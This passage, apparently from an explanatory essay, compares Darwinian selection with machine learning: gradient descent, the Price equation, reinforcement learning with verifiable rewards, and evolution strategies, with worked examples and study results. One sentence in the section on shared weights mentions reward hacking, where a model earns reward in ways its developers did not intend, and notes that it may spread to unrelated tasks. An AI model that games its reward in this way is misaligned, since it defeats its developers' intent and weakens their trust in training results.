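The acceptance rule that Whitelam and colleagues use comes from physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that evolutionary biologists have no use for such a temperature. But the result doesn't depend on this particular rule. Suppose that a parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, which differs by a small random change *ε*, and that only one of the two founds the next generation. Let *g* now be the gradient of fitness, and let the mutant win with probability ½ + *k*(*g* · *ε*), where *k* is the strength of selection. The average change is

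E[½*ε*] + *k* E[*ε*(*g* · *ε*)]

The first part is zero if mutations are symmetric. If each component of *ε* varies independently with variance *σ*², the second part is *kσ*²*g*, which is a step up the gradient. This proof relies on six assumptions, and real populations depart from all of them.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The fitness of a given genome never changes | Rivals and surroundings alter the slope as the lineage climbs, as when a network trains against an opponent that is also learning. |
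| A genome is a fixed number of continuous values | DNA changes in jumps, so there are differences in fitness between variants but no exact gradient. |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts towards the directions in which mutations are more common. |
| Mutations are extremely small | Selection acts on differences in fitness across a distance, which the slope at one point may not predict. |
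| Only one or two individuals exist at a time | Several mutants spread at once, and no single point describes the population. |
| Individuals do not exchange genes | Useful combinations can form from separate lineages, and can also break up. |

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A large population behaves much like a single lineage if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) derived stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of an established model in population genetics. The link between selection and gradients is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande described the change in a population's average traits as the product of the traits' genetic variation and the gradient of fitness.

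However, many things follow gradients without being under selection. In the 2023 LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 asked why people compare the two at all, and one reply suggested the swimming of *E. coli* as a better comparison. A single bacterium, within its lifetime, alternates between swimming roughly straight and tumbling at random. It swims straight more when it senses more food, so it drifts towards the food. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues likewise adapts a result about simulated particles moving under a force. Following a gradient on average is therefore weak evidence that a process is Darwinian.

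### Frank's law and the missing population

The formula that Frank derives from the Price equation in his 2025 paper is more general, since it assumes no particular kind of mutation or rule of survival:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* is a list of traits or weights, and Δ*θ* is the change in their average values. Frank calls *M* the metric, *f* the force, *b* the bias and *ξ* the noise. He obtains *Mf* from the selection term of the Price equation and *b* from the transmission term, then adds *ξ* for random effects.

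The three birds in the earlier example had beaks 8, 10 and 12 mm long and fitnesses of 0, 1 and 2. The force is the slope of fitness against the trait, which is 0.5 per millimetre. The metric, *M*, is the variance of the trait, (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. Multiplying the two gives 1.33 mm, the selection term found before. The bias is −0.5 mm, because the offspring had smaller beaks than their parents. When there are several traits, *M* is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and which traits vary together.

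| Term | The three birds | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Force, *f* | Slope of fitness against beak length | Gradient of performance |
| Metric, *M* | Variance of beak length | Learning rate, the same for every weight |
| Bias, *b* | Offspring's smaller beaks | Zero in the simplest version |
| Noise, *ξ* | None in the example | Sampling noise from the batch |

Other training methods fill in the terms differently. Some add momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into the next one, and others shrink all the weights slightly towards zero. Frank counts both as bias. Adam, a widely used method, combines momentum with a separate metric for each weight. This metric shortens the step for weights whose recent gradients have been large or noisy.

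The difficulty comes when the population shrinks to a single network. If the birds' beaks were 9.9, 10 and 10.1 mm, and the slope was still 0.5, the variance would be 0.0067 and the selection term only 0.0033 mm. If all the beaks were 10 mm, both would be zero. A single network's parameters would therefore never change if *M* were still the variance of a population. Frank replaces the covariance matrix with a metric from another source, such as a learning rate chosen by the developer or a measure of the curvature of the loss. The equation keeps its form, but *M* no longer represents differences between individuals.

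The Price equation, applied literally to one network, puts the gradient step in the transmission term, while in Frank's law the same step appears as *Mf*, which came from the selection term. Both are legitimate ways to write the change, so they don't contradict each other. Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", so it can't show that a network trained alone has undergone selection.

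The source of the metric also affects what a process can do. Suppose that the gradient is (3, 4) but the members of a population differ only in the first trait. Selection can then move the average only along the first trait, although the second offers the steeper improvement. Gradient descent moves along both. Selection also reduces the variance in a population, whereas a learning rate falls during training only if developers choose to lower it, as they often do.

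Grimmer thinks that Frank's law only classifies algorithms and doesn't show which evolutionary process could produce them, so he tries to supply one. He imagines a large asexual population, divides it into smaller groups and follows the average genome of one group. The variance within the group then acts as the metric, so a learning rate of 0.01 corresponds to a variance of 0.01 in each weight among the group's members. Mutation adds variance in every generation, and to a first approximation, any of this added variance that does not widen the group must appear as random movement of the group's average. Grimmer proves that adding exactly this amount of noise makes stochastic gradient descent a faithful simulation of asexual evolution. Adam also needs a change to its momentum.

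This answers the complaint that gradients are foreign to evolution. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) similarly links the metric to the covariance of genotypes and recovers stochastic gradient descent as a special case. But ordinary training does not add the noise that Grimmer requires. Even with that noise, and even if the formula were accurate, the population would exist only in the interpretation, because the computer stores one set of weights and never compares it with its imaginary neighbours.

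### Where real populations behave differently

Gradient descent and natural selection differ in some practical ways when steps are of ordinary size. A large mutation can land on the far side of a valley in the fitness landscape, and selection will keep it if fitness there is higher. A gradient step depends only on the slope at its starting point, which may lead away from the valley. The noise from small batches can carry a network out of some poor solutions, but again training does not test whether a particular jump was worthwhile.

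Sexual reproduction adds recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. The equivalence can still hold under recombination when mutations are tiny, fitness is fixed and genes mix thoroughly, because each mutation then spreads or disappears almost independently. Recombination matters more when genes are useful only in combination. Grimmer describes how this worried the geneticist Sewall Wright, who saw that mating with individuals that lack a useful combination would break it up. Wright suggested that small, isolated groups could protect such combinations and also drift through less fit ones that would stop a large population. A single network doesn't need this protection because all its weights pass to the next step together, but it also can't gain useful parts from another network.

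Populations can stay diverse for a very long time. Two species may settle on different fitness peaks, and two types within a species may persist because each does better when it is rare. A single network has only one set of weights, and averaging over many networks doesn't solve this. If half of the training runs reached one good solution and half reached another, the average of their weights could lie in the poor region between them. Whitelam and colleagues found that gradient descent agrees with an average of many runs, but this agreement is least informative in cases where diversity is especially important.

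### Competition inside the network

The population might consist of parts of the network. One source of this idea is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The smaller network could often match the full one. They concluded that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", whose starting weights happen to suit the task. This is selection in Price's broad sense, because the researchers kept a subset of the weights. But nothing reproduced, and the researchers, rather than gradient descent, removed the other weights.

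*Pruning as Evolution* (2026) applies selection within training, treating the parts of a network as populations under selection pressure and the disappearance of unneeded parts as extinction. It rightly stresses that no part can assess the whole network, so any competition has to work through local effects. But extinction requires only that some things survive and others don't, while Darwinian selection also requires the survivors to leave descendants.

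The best argument for reproduction inside a network is that useful parts can grow as populations do. In the two-weight network above, the strength of the path from input to output is *uv*. A larger network can have many such paths side by side. In one small step, *u* changes by *ηcv* and *v* by *ηcu*, where *η* is the learning rate and *c* measures how much strengthening the path would reduce the loss. The path's strength therefore changes by about *ηc*(*u*² + *v*²). If *u* and *v* are equal, this is 2*ηc* times the current strength, so the path grows in proportion to its strength, as a strain of bacteria grows in proportion to its numbers.

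Suppose two paths have strengths of 0.01 and 0.04. If 2*ηc* is 0.1 for both, they grow by 10% and keep their shares of the total. If the weaker path is twice as useful, it grows by 20% and its share rises. The Price equation then has a positive selection term, if we count strength in place of offspring. The paths also compete when they correct the same error, because *c* falls to zero for both once the error is gone. But the resemblance to selection depends on the design of the network. If each path had only one weight, that weight would change by *ηc* however strong it already was, so a path would gain nothing from starting strong.

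Strengthening still differs from reproduction. When a bacterium divides, a mutation can change one of the two cells while the other continues as before. A large population therefore has many chances to produce an improvement, and it can keep the old version in the meantime. A path that doubles in strength is still one path, so any change to it alters the only version.

It is also unclear where one competitor ends and another begins. Researchers use the word circuit for a group of parts that together carry out a task. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) counts a group as a circuit only if disabling any one part destroys the ability. By this definition, a circuit can be identified only after it has formed. The paper reports that performance on the target task stayed almost flat until then, which suggests that an incomplete circuit did not improve performance. If so, the gradient can't favour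 the circuit as a unit while it is forming, though parts that are useful on their own may form early. The paper's wider theory of how circuits form rests on an assumption that remains unproved for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Developers can build clearer competitors into a network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides some layers into modules that compete for data to process and for neurons. The modules came to specialise in different groups of data, and the network remained as accurate as one without them. The researchers wrote this competition into the loss and tested it in a controlled setting with only a few divided layers. The result is good evidence that competition can organise a network, but a module that wins more data or neurons grows without reproducing.

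A circuit would show evidence of reproduction if its weights appeared again elsewhere in the network and the two copies then changed separately, as duplicated genes do in a genome. Ordinary gradient descent has no operation that copies weights from one place to another. Similar circuits may still arise in several places, but they do so because similar gradients shaped them, not because one descended from another.

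## Reinforcement learning as selection among sampled outputs

Reinforcement learning has a more obvious population of variants than ordinary gradient descent. The model produces several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The variants are behaviours of one network, not separate networks.

### Behaviours as variants

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict the next token in a large collection of existing text. At each point, a gradient step makes the token that actually comes next in the text more probable. This training doesn't require sampling outputs from the model, so there are none to compare.

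Many developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as selection can't change a population whose members are equally fit.

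In terms of weights, a reinforcement learning update is still a gradient step on a single network, with no selection term in the Price equation. But we can treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible outputs, and count each output's probability as its share of a population. The change in average reward then belongs entirely to the selection term. The same description would fit next-token training, which also changes the probabilities of outputs. Reinforcement learning is a stronger candidate for selection because the model's own outputs vary, and differences in their rewards cause the change in probabilities.

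Psychologists have long described animal learning as a form of selection. B. F. Skinner's *Selection by consequences* (1981) traced human behaviour partly to the conditions of survival that shaped the species and partly to the conditions of reinforcement that shape each person's habits. A rat that happens to press a lever and gets food will press it more often, much as a useful mutation becomes more common.

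Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, sought a definition of selection that would cover biological evolution, the immune system and learning from consequences without becoming empty. Their definition requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some things to replicate more than others. Hull and Glenn later accepted that learning fits this definition less easily than genes or immune cells do. One difficulty is that a lever press leaves no copy of itself. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* argues that selection can explain behaviour only if we think of behaviour as a population whose composition changes, and that a plausible explanation must name the mechanism.

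When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a program scores an answer, and the update changes the weights to make that answer and similar ones more or less likely. The model retains a tendency to behave in a certain way rather than a copy of the answer.

The variation is partly guided, because the model's earlier training favours sensible answers over random strings, much as Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry favoured plausible molecules. But the first batch of answers does not depend on the reward. A developer who rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones would start with the same mixture of answers, and only later batches would differ.

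### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theorists describe selection among a fixed set of types with the replicator equation:

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward over the population. Types that do better than average become more common, and those that do worse become rarer. If the rewards are fixed, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards, so it stops rising once all the types still present have the same reward.

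Whether a training method follows this equation depends on how it changes the model's probabilities. A language model computes a score for each option, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of adjusting the scores. The plain policy gradient follows the slope of the expected reward and changes each score at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). The natural policy gradient measures step size by the change in the probabilities rather than the scores. This removes the factor *p*ᵢ and leaves a rate of *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

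The natural gradient reproduces the replicator equation exactly. Under a softmax, the proportional growth of an option's probability equals the change in its score minus the probability-weighted average change across all scores. The natural gradient changes each score by *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, and these changes average to zero because rewards above the mean offset those below it. The proportional growth is therefore *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, as in the replicator equation.

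Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B and C are right. The average reward is 0.3.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, natural gradient | Rate of change, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.069 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | +0.14 | +0.050 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.07 | +0.018 |

With the natural gradient, the probabilities of B and C both initially grow at a relative rate of 70% per unit of time. With the plain gradient, B's grows at 25% and C's at 18%, although both answers earn the same reward. The plain gradient gives an extra advantage to whichever right answer was already more common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes that the natural gradient preserves the ratios between equally good options, unlike the plain gradient.

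The extra factor also makes the plain gradient slow to return to an option that has become rare. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's coin, which shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A player trained with the plain gradient learns to choose heads, and tails becomes so improbable that its score barely rises when tails starts to win. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the player's shortfall compared with the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A player trained with an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation had a nearly constant shortfall.

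These comparisons assume that the learner sees the reward for every option. When it sees rewards only for the options it samples, it has to divide each reward by the option's probability to correct for how seldom rare options appear. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this division cancels the extra factor in the plain gradient. The replicator version lacks that factor, so the division remains and makes its updates noisier. GRPO and its relatives are policy gradient methods, so the replicator equation is an idealisation of RLVR.

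### Tilting probabilities by reward

Developers often add a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. If the strength of the penalty is *β*, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has the probabilities

*p*ᵢ′ ∝ *p*ᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ/*β*)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total. (The penalty here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The same formula gives one step of the replicator equation in a version where time moves in jumps.

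With *β* = 1, answer A keeps its weight of 0.7, because exp(0) = 1. B's weight becomes 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and C's becomes 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.516, gives new probabilities of about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The chance of a right answer has risen from 0.30 to 0.54, and B is still twice as likely as C. A weaker penalty makes selection stronger. As *β* approaches zero, A's probability approaches zero, while B's approaches two thirds and C's one third.

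An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that a softmax never gives exactly zero, so in principle every permitted text is possible. In practice, many right answers are so improbable that the model would never produce them in any feasible number of attempts, and training cannot reward an answer that never appears.

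### Whether training only reweights existing abilities

If reinforcement learning behaved exactly like this formula, it could make a model more reliable but not give it abilities its starting version lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a large *k* reveals abilities the model rarely uses.

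They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but their starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on other problems from the same collection and on a separate set called MATH500:

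| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, another version of the model solved 19 after training. Its starting model had solved those 19 and four others. Most of the starting models' successes were probably not lucky guesses. The researchers read the answers to the hardest solvable problems in a grade-school set and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had answered correctly.

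One reply was that such training had been too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. In the tilting formula, such resets let gains accumulate, and a single reset would raise the chance of a right answer in the example above from 0.54 to 0.76. The NVIDIA model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

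However, higher accuracy on a single attempt is compatible with pure reweighting. Wu and colleagues, who included NVIDIA researchers, tested models from the same series, taking thousands of samples for many of the questions. The later of two versions solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of the largest improvements were on problems that the starting model could already solve given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, a trained model had 96% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

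Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the overall decline hides real gains. If one answer in eight is right, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can barely raise pass@256 but can still narrow the kinds of answer the model gives. In their experiments, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks.

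They then developed a method that concentrates on such problems. On AIME 2025, a competition set, it reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the starting model and 46.7% for GRPO. But the set has only 30 problems, so the lead over the starting model was three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

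*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives stronger evidence for new abilities. It used families of synthetic programming problems that the starting models failed even with many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward during training, the models abruptly became nearly perfect. This change is hard to attribute to chance in sampling, although synthetic families may be easier to master than a varied set of real problems.

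Two studies help explain why the results differ. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. After supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its starting model on competition mathematics at every number of attempts tested.

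Rare abilities are particularly easy to lose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems most at risk were those the starting model could solve only with repeated sampling. If that model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing a right one. Populations of organisms can similarly lose rare useful variants by chance, a process biologists call genetic drift.

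An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes close to selection among known variants. The researchers taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Some copies learned to work forwards through the steps, some to work backwards, and some to use either method at random. All three groups began with an accuracy of about 80% on short puzzles, and then had reinforcement learning on longer ones. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forwards-only models and 50% for the backwards-only models, but the models that knew both methods reached at least 95%.

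The models improved mainly by using the method that suited each kind of puzzle. They also carried out the methods more accurately, but the researchers saw no new methods. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce large gains, but because the researchers had taught only two methods, it is weaker evidence about what a model that knew many more could discover.

Two further papers suggest that RLVR changes a model's outputs much more than its internal workings. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR altered the distribution of answers without reshaping how models internally represented arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models keep relying on features they learned earlier, so they improve most on easy problems. Training on hard problems can still make new ones solvable, but models then forget how to solve some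 easy ones.

The evidence suggests that RLVR mainly reweights outputs the model could already produce, although some models did gain the ability to solve new problems. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weaker evidence about much larger ones.

### Outputs that share weights

The replicator equation treats each output as a separate type, but a network's outputs all depend on the same weights. An update that rewards one answer can therefore also change how likely the model is to give answers it never sampled, whereas the growth of one bacterial strain leaves the genomes of other strains unchanged.

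The size of the effect depends on how the two answers' gradients align. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient of answer *i*'s score, and suppose training moves the weights by *ηg*ᵢ to raise that score. The score of another answer *j* then changes by about *η*(*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ). In a network with two weights, let the rewarded answer have the gradient (1, 1) and two unsampled answers the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If *η* is 0.1, the rewarded answer's score rises by 0.2, while the scores of the unsampled answers change by +0.1 and −0.1, regardless of whether those answers are good.

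Unsampled answers can also become more likely under pure selection, because probabilities must add up to 1. If training eliminated wrong answers that together had 90% of the probability, every other answer would become ten times as likely. This might explain part of Chen and colleagues' result from training only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong. But a one-in-a-million answer would still be unlikely to be sampled, at one in 100,000. The increase would also be proportionally the same for all the remaining answers, whereas updates to shared weights can make some of them more likely relative to others.

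Training on one kind of problem affects performance on others. In the cross-domain study, reinforcement learning on other subjects improved mathematics, though the study attributed this mostly to mathematical ability the models already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to the training of a four-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on chains of three problems, which it had not trained on, from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on the separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

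These results complicate the idea that an output with no practical chance of appearing can't be selected. Suppose that a solution needs five steps, that the model gets each right 20% of the time, and that the steps succeed independently. The whole solution appears about three times in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would produce the whole solution 59% of the time without ever being rewarded for it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument for new abilities. Whether the result counts as reweighting depends on whether the unit is the step or the whole solution, because training has only made familiar steps more common but has produced a solution that was previously out of reach.

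Steps are rarely so independent in practice. Models can recombine what training has strengthened, but not reliably. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, teaching each skill separately. Even after mastering both skills, the models failed in almost all cases on problems that required them together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success with a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to use arrangements of operations absent from training, although some arrangements remained difficult.

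Shared weights can also spread behaviour that does nothing to earn reward. This resembles genetic hitchhiking, except that a hitchhiking gene must be present in the individual that reproduces, whereas a network can become more likely to behave in ways that appeared in none of the rewarded outputs. This is one reason why reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, might affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. Predicting which behaviours reinforcement learning will make common therefore requires knowing which ones depend on the same weights, as well as which ones earn reward.

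## Evolutionary search, from random mutation to edits proposed by language models

Evolutionary search compares different networks or programs, whereas reinforcement learning compares different outputs of one network. It makes variants, scores them and uses the scores to choose what the next round starts from. In the simplest version, the variants come from random changes and the best one survives, which is about as close to Darwin's process as neural network training gets. Other versions combine the scores of many variants to estimate a slope, or give a language model the goal and have it write each variant.

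### Mutating weights and keeping the best

A genetic algorithm for neural networks copies a network several times, adds a small random number to every weight of each copy, scores the copies, and repeats the process with only the best ones. Some versions also mix the weights of two parents, in imitation of sexual reproduction. This clearly meets Lewontin's conditions, because the networks differ, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies inherit their parent's weights. The mutations are symmetric noise, so they score 0 on the scale of guidance, and all the progress comes from selection.

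In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic used a search of this kind to train a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They tested 20 mutants at each step, and accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps, or 16,000 tested networks. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but far below what gradient descent achieves on this task.

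A random mutation can improve a network even if it points far from the gradient, as long as it points at least slightly uphill. This matters because Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in more than about 100 dimensions, a random change has no realistic chance of pointing within 30 degrees of the gradient. About half of the directions they sampled from random starting weights improved the network, but every direction they sampled at the end of training made it worse. Random mutation therefore becomes less productive as a network improves, whatever the size of the population.

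They also argue that the exact gradient matters less than it seems, because gradient descent itself moves in widely scattered directions. With batches of four examples, the most common angle between two possible updates was about 80 degrees. But two random directions in a space of 9,854 dimensions are almost always within two degrees of perpendicular, so these updates point in much more similar directions than random mutations do.

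Mutation can be biased without being guided, as Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025) illustrate in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*. They simulated a mixture of molecules that bind in pairs, with the bond strengths serving as weights. In each round, they mutated the bonds at random, scored several variants and kept the best. Mutations tended to weaken bonds, as they would in real DNA, whether or not weaker bonds helped. After 400 generations, the mixture could distinguish three classes of chemical input, and selection had overcome the bias toward weaker bonds enough for the strongest bond to reach the simulation's maximum. Performance correlated closely with that of gradient descent on the same problem, though the system was small, with six inputs and three outputs.

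### Averaging the mutants

Evolution strategies (ES) also mutate weights at random. They make many copies of one parent network, add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to each copy's weights and score the results. They then move the parent's weights by the average of the added noise, weighted by each copy's score, instead of keeping the best mutant.

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and its performance is f(θ) = −θ², which is highest at θ = 0. The parent has θ = 2, and its two copies differ from it by +0.1 and −0.1.

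| Copy | Perturbation | Score | Perturbation × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2.1 | +0.1 | −4.41 | −0.441 |
| θ = 1.9 | −0.1 | −3.61 | +0.361 |

The last column averages −0.04. Dividing this by 0.01, the variance of the perturbations, gives a slope of −4, which is the true gradient of −θ² at θ = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parent moves from 2 to 1.6. This update did not require calculating a derivative, and neither of the tested copies was at 1.6.

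With many weights, *N* copies and noise of scale *σ*, the estimate is

slope ≈ (1/*Nσ*) Σ *R*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

where *σε*ᵢ is the perturbation of copy *i* and *R*ᵢ its score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain that its expected value is the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average score of all the networks scattered around the parent. The smoothed objective has a slope even where the score jumps, as it does when answers are simply right or wrong.

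### Whether discarded offspring form lineages

The copies in an evolution strategy vary, but none of them survives. Together they pass on a change to the parent, weighted by their scores. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used on language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, they convert each score to *Z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and move the parent by *α* times the average of *Zε*. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) use the same method in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and set *α* to half of *σ*.

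With that setting, the step equals the selection term of the Price equation for a population where each copy has fitness 1 + *Z*/2. A copy one standard deviation above average has a fitness of 1.5, and one that far below has 0.5. The match fails for a copy more than two standard deviations below average, because its fitness would be negative and an organism can't leave fewer than zero offspring. An evolution strategy doesn't have this limit because it can move the parent away from a bad copy.

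So the copies undergo selection in the focused sense, but none founds a lineage, because the next parent is a blend of them all. With 30 copies, that parent inherits only a thirtieth of the perturbation of a copy that scored two standard deviations above average. If that copy did well because several changes worked together, a thirtieth of each may achieve nothing, whereas a genetic algorithm would have passed on the whole combination. The only lineage in an evolution strategy is the succession of parents, each with exactly one descendant, as in gradient descent. Each round replaces the variation with fresh noise, so differences between copies never accumulate.

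Kucharavy and colleagues think this blending is a mistake. In their experiment, the mutations that improved a network were at right angles to one another, and they see no reason why a mixture of two should be an improvement. But almost any two random directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles, so the measurement is weak evidence against blending. On a smooth slope, mixing helps. If a step of length 1 east and a step of length 1 north each gain one point, a step of the same length north-east gains about 1.4. The objection is stronger where the landscape is rugged, or where a change works only as part of a combination.

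### How the cost grows with the number of weights

Unlike backpropagation, an evolution strategy gets only one number from each copy of the network, its score. If there are far fewer copies than weights, only about √(*N*/*d*) of the step lies along the gradient, where *N* is the number of copies and *d* is the number of weights. For 30 copies of a network with four billion weights, that is about one part in 11,500. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the work needed to search among weights grew with the square of their number. Researchers therefore long assumed that the method was hopeless for large language models.

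For small mutations to remain equivalent to gradient descent, the noise must also shrink as networks grow. Changing each of a network's *d* weights by about *σ* produces a mutation with a total length of about *σ*√*d*, so tiny changes to individual weights can add up to a large mutation. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the expected update converges to the gradient if *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth objectives.

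Each copy also needs its own weights, which makes large populations slow to run. Sarkar and colleagues speed this up by building each perturbation from two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full perturbation contains about 16.8 million random numbers, while their smallest version contains 8,192. They report a hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-parameter models with large populations. Although each perturbation is very restricted, the weighted sum of them need not be. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that using thin matrices adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width, assuming the score is locally linear. Their own variant tests each perturbation once instead of in both directions. Given equal running time, it improved on the original in eleven of fourteen settings and was never significantly worse.

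Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random weights, using populations of up to 1,048,576. It predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per character-sized unit against 3.58, where lower is better). The two networks had different designs, and the largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU hours. Blind variation still takes a great deal of computation without a good starting model.

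### Evolution strategies on large language models

Starting from a trained language model makes the method far cheaper. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies per step to adjust all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. The task was Countdown, the game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO. These are four of the seven models they tested, with accuracy in per cent:

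| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

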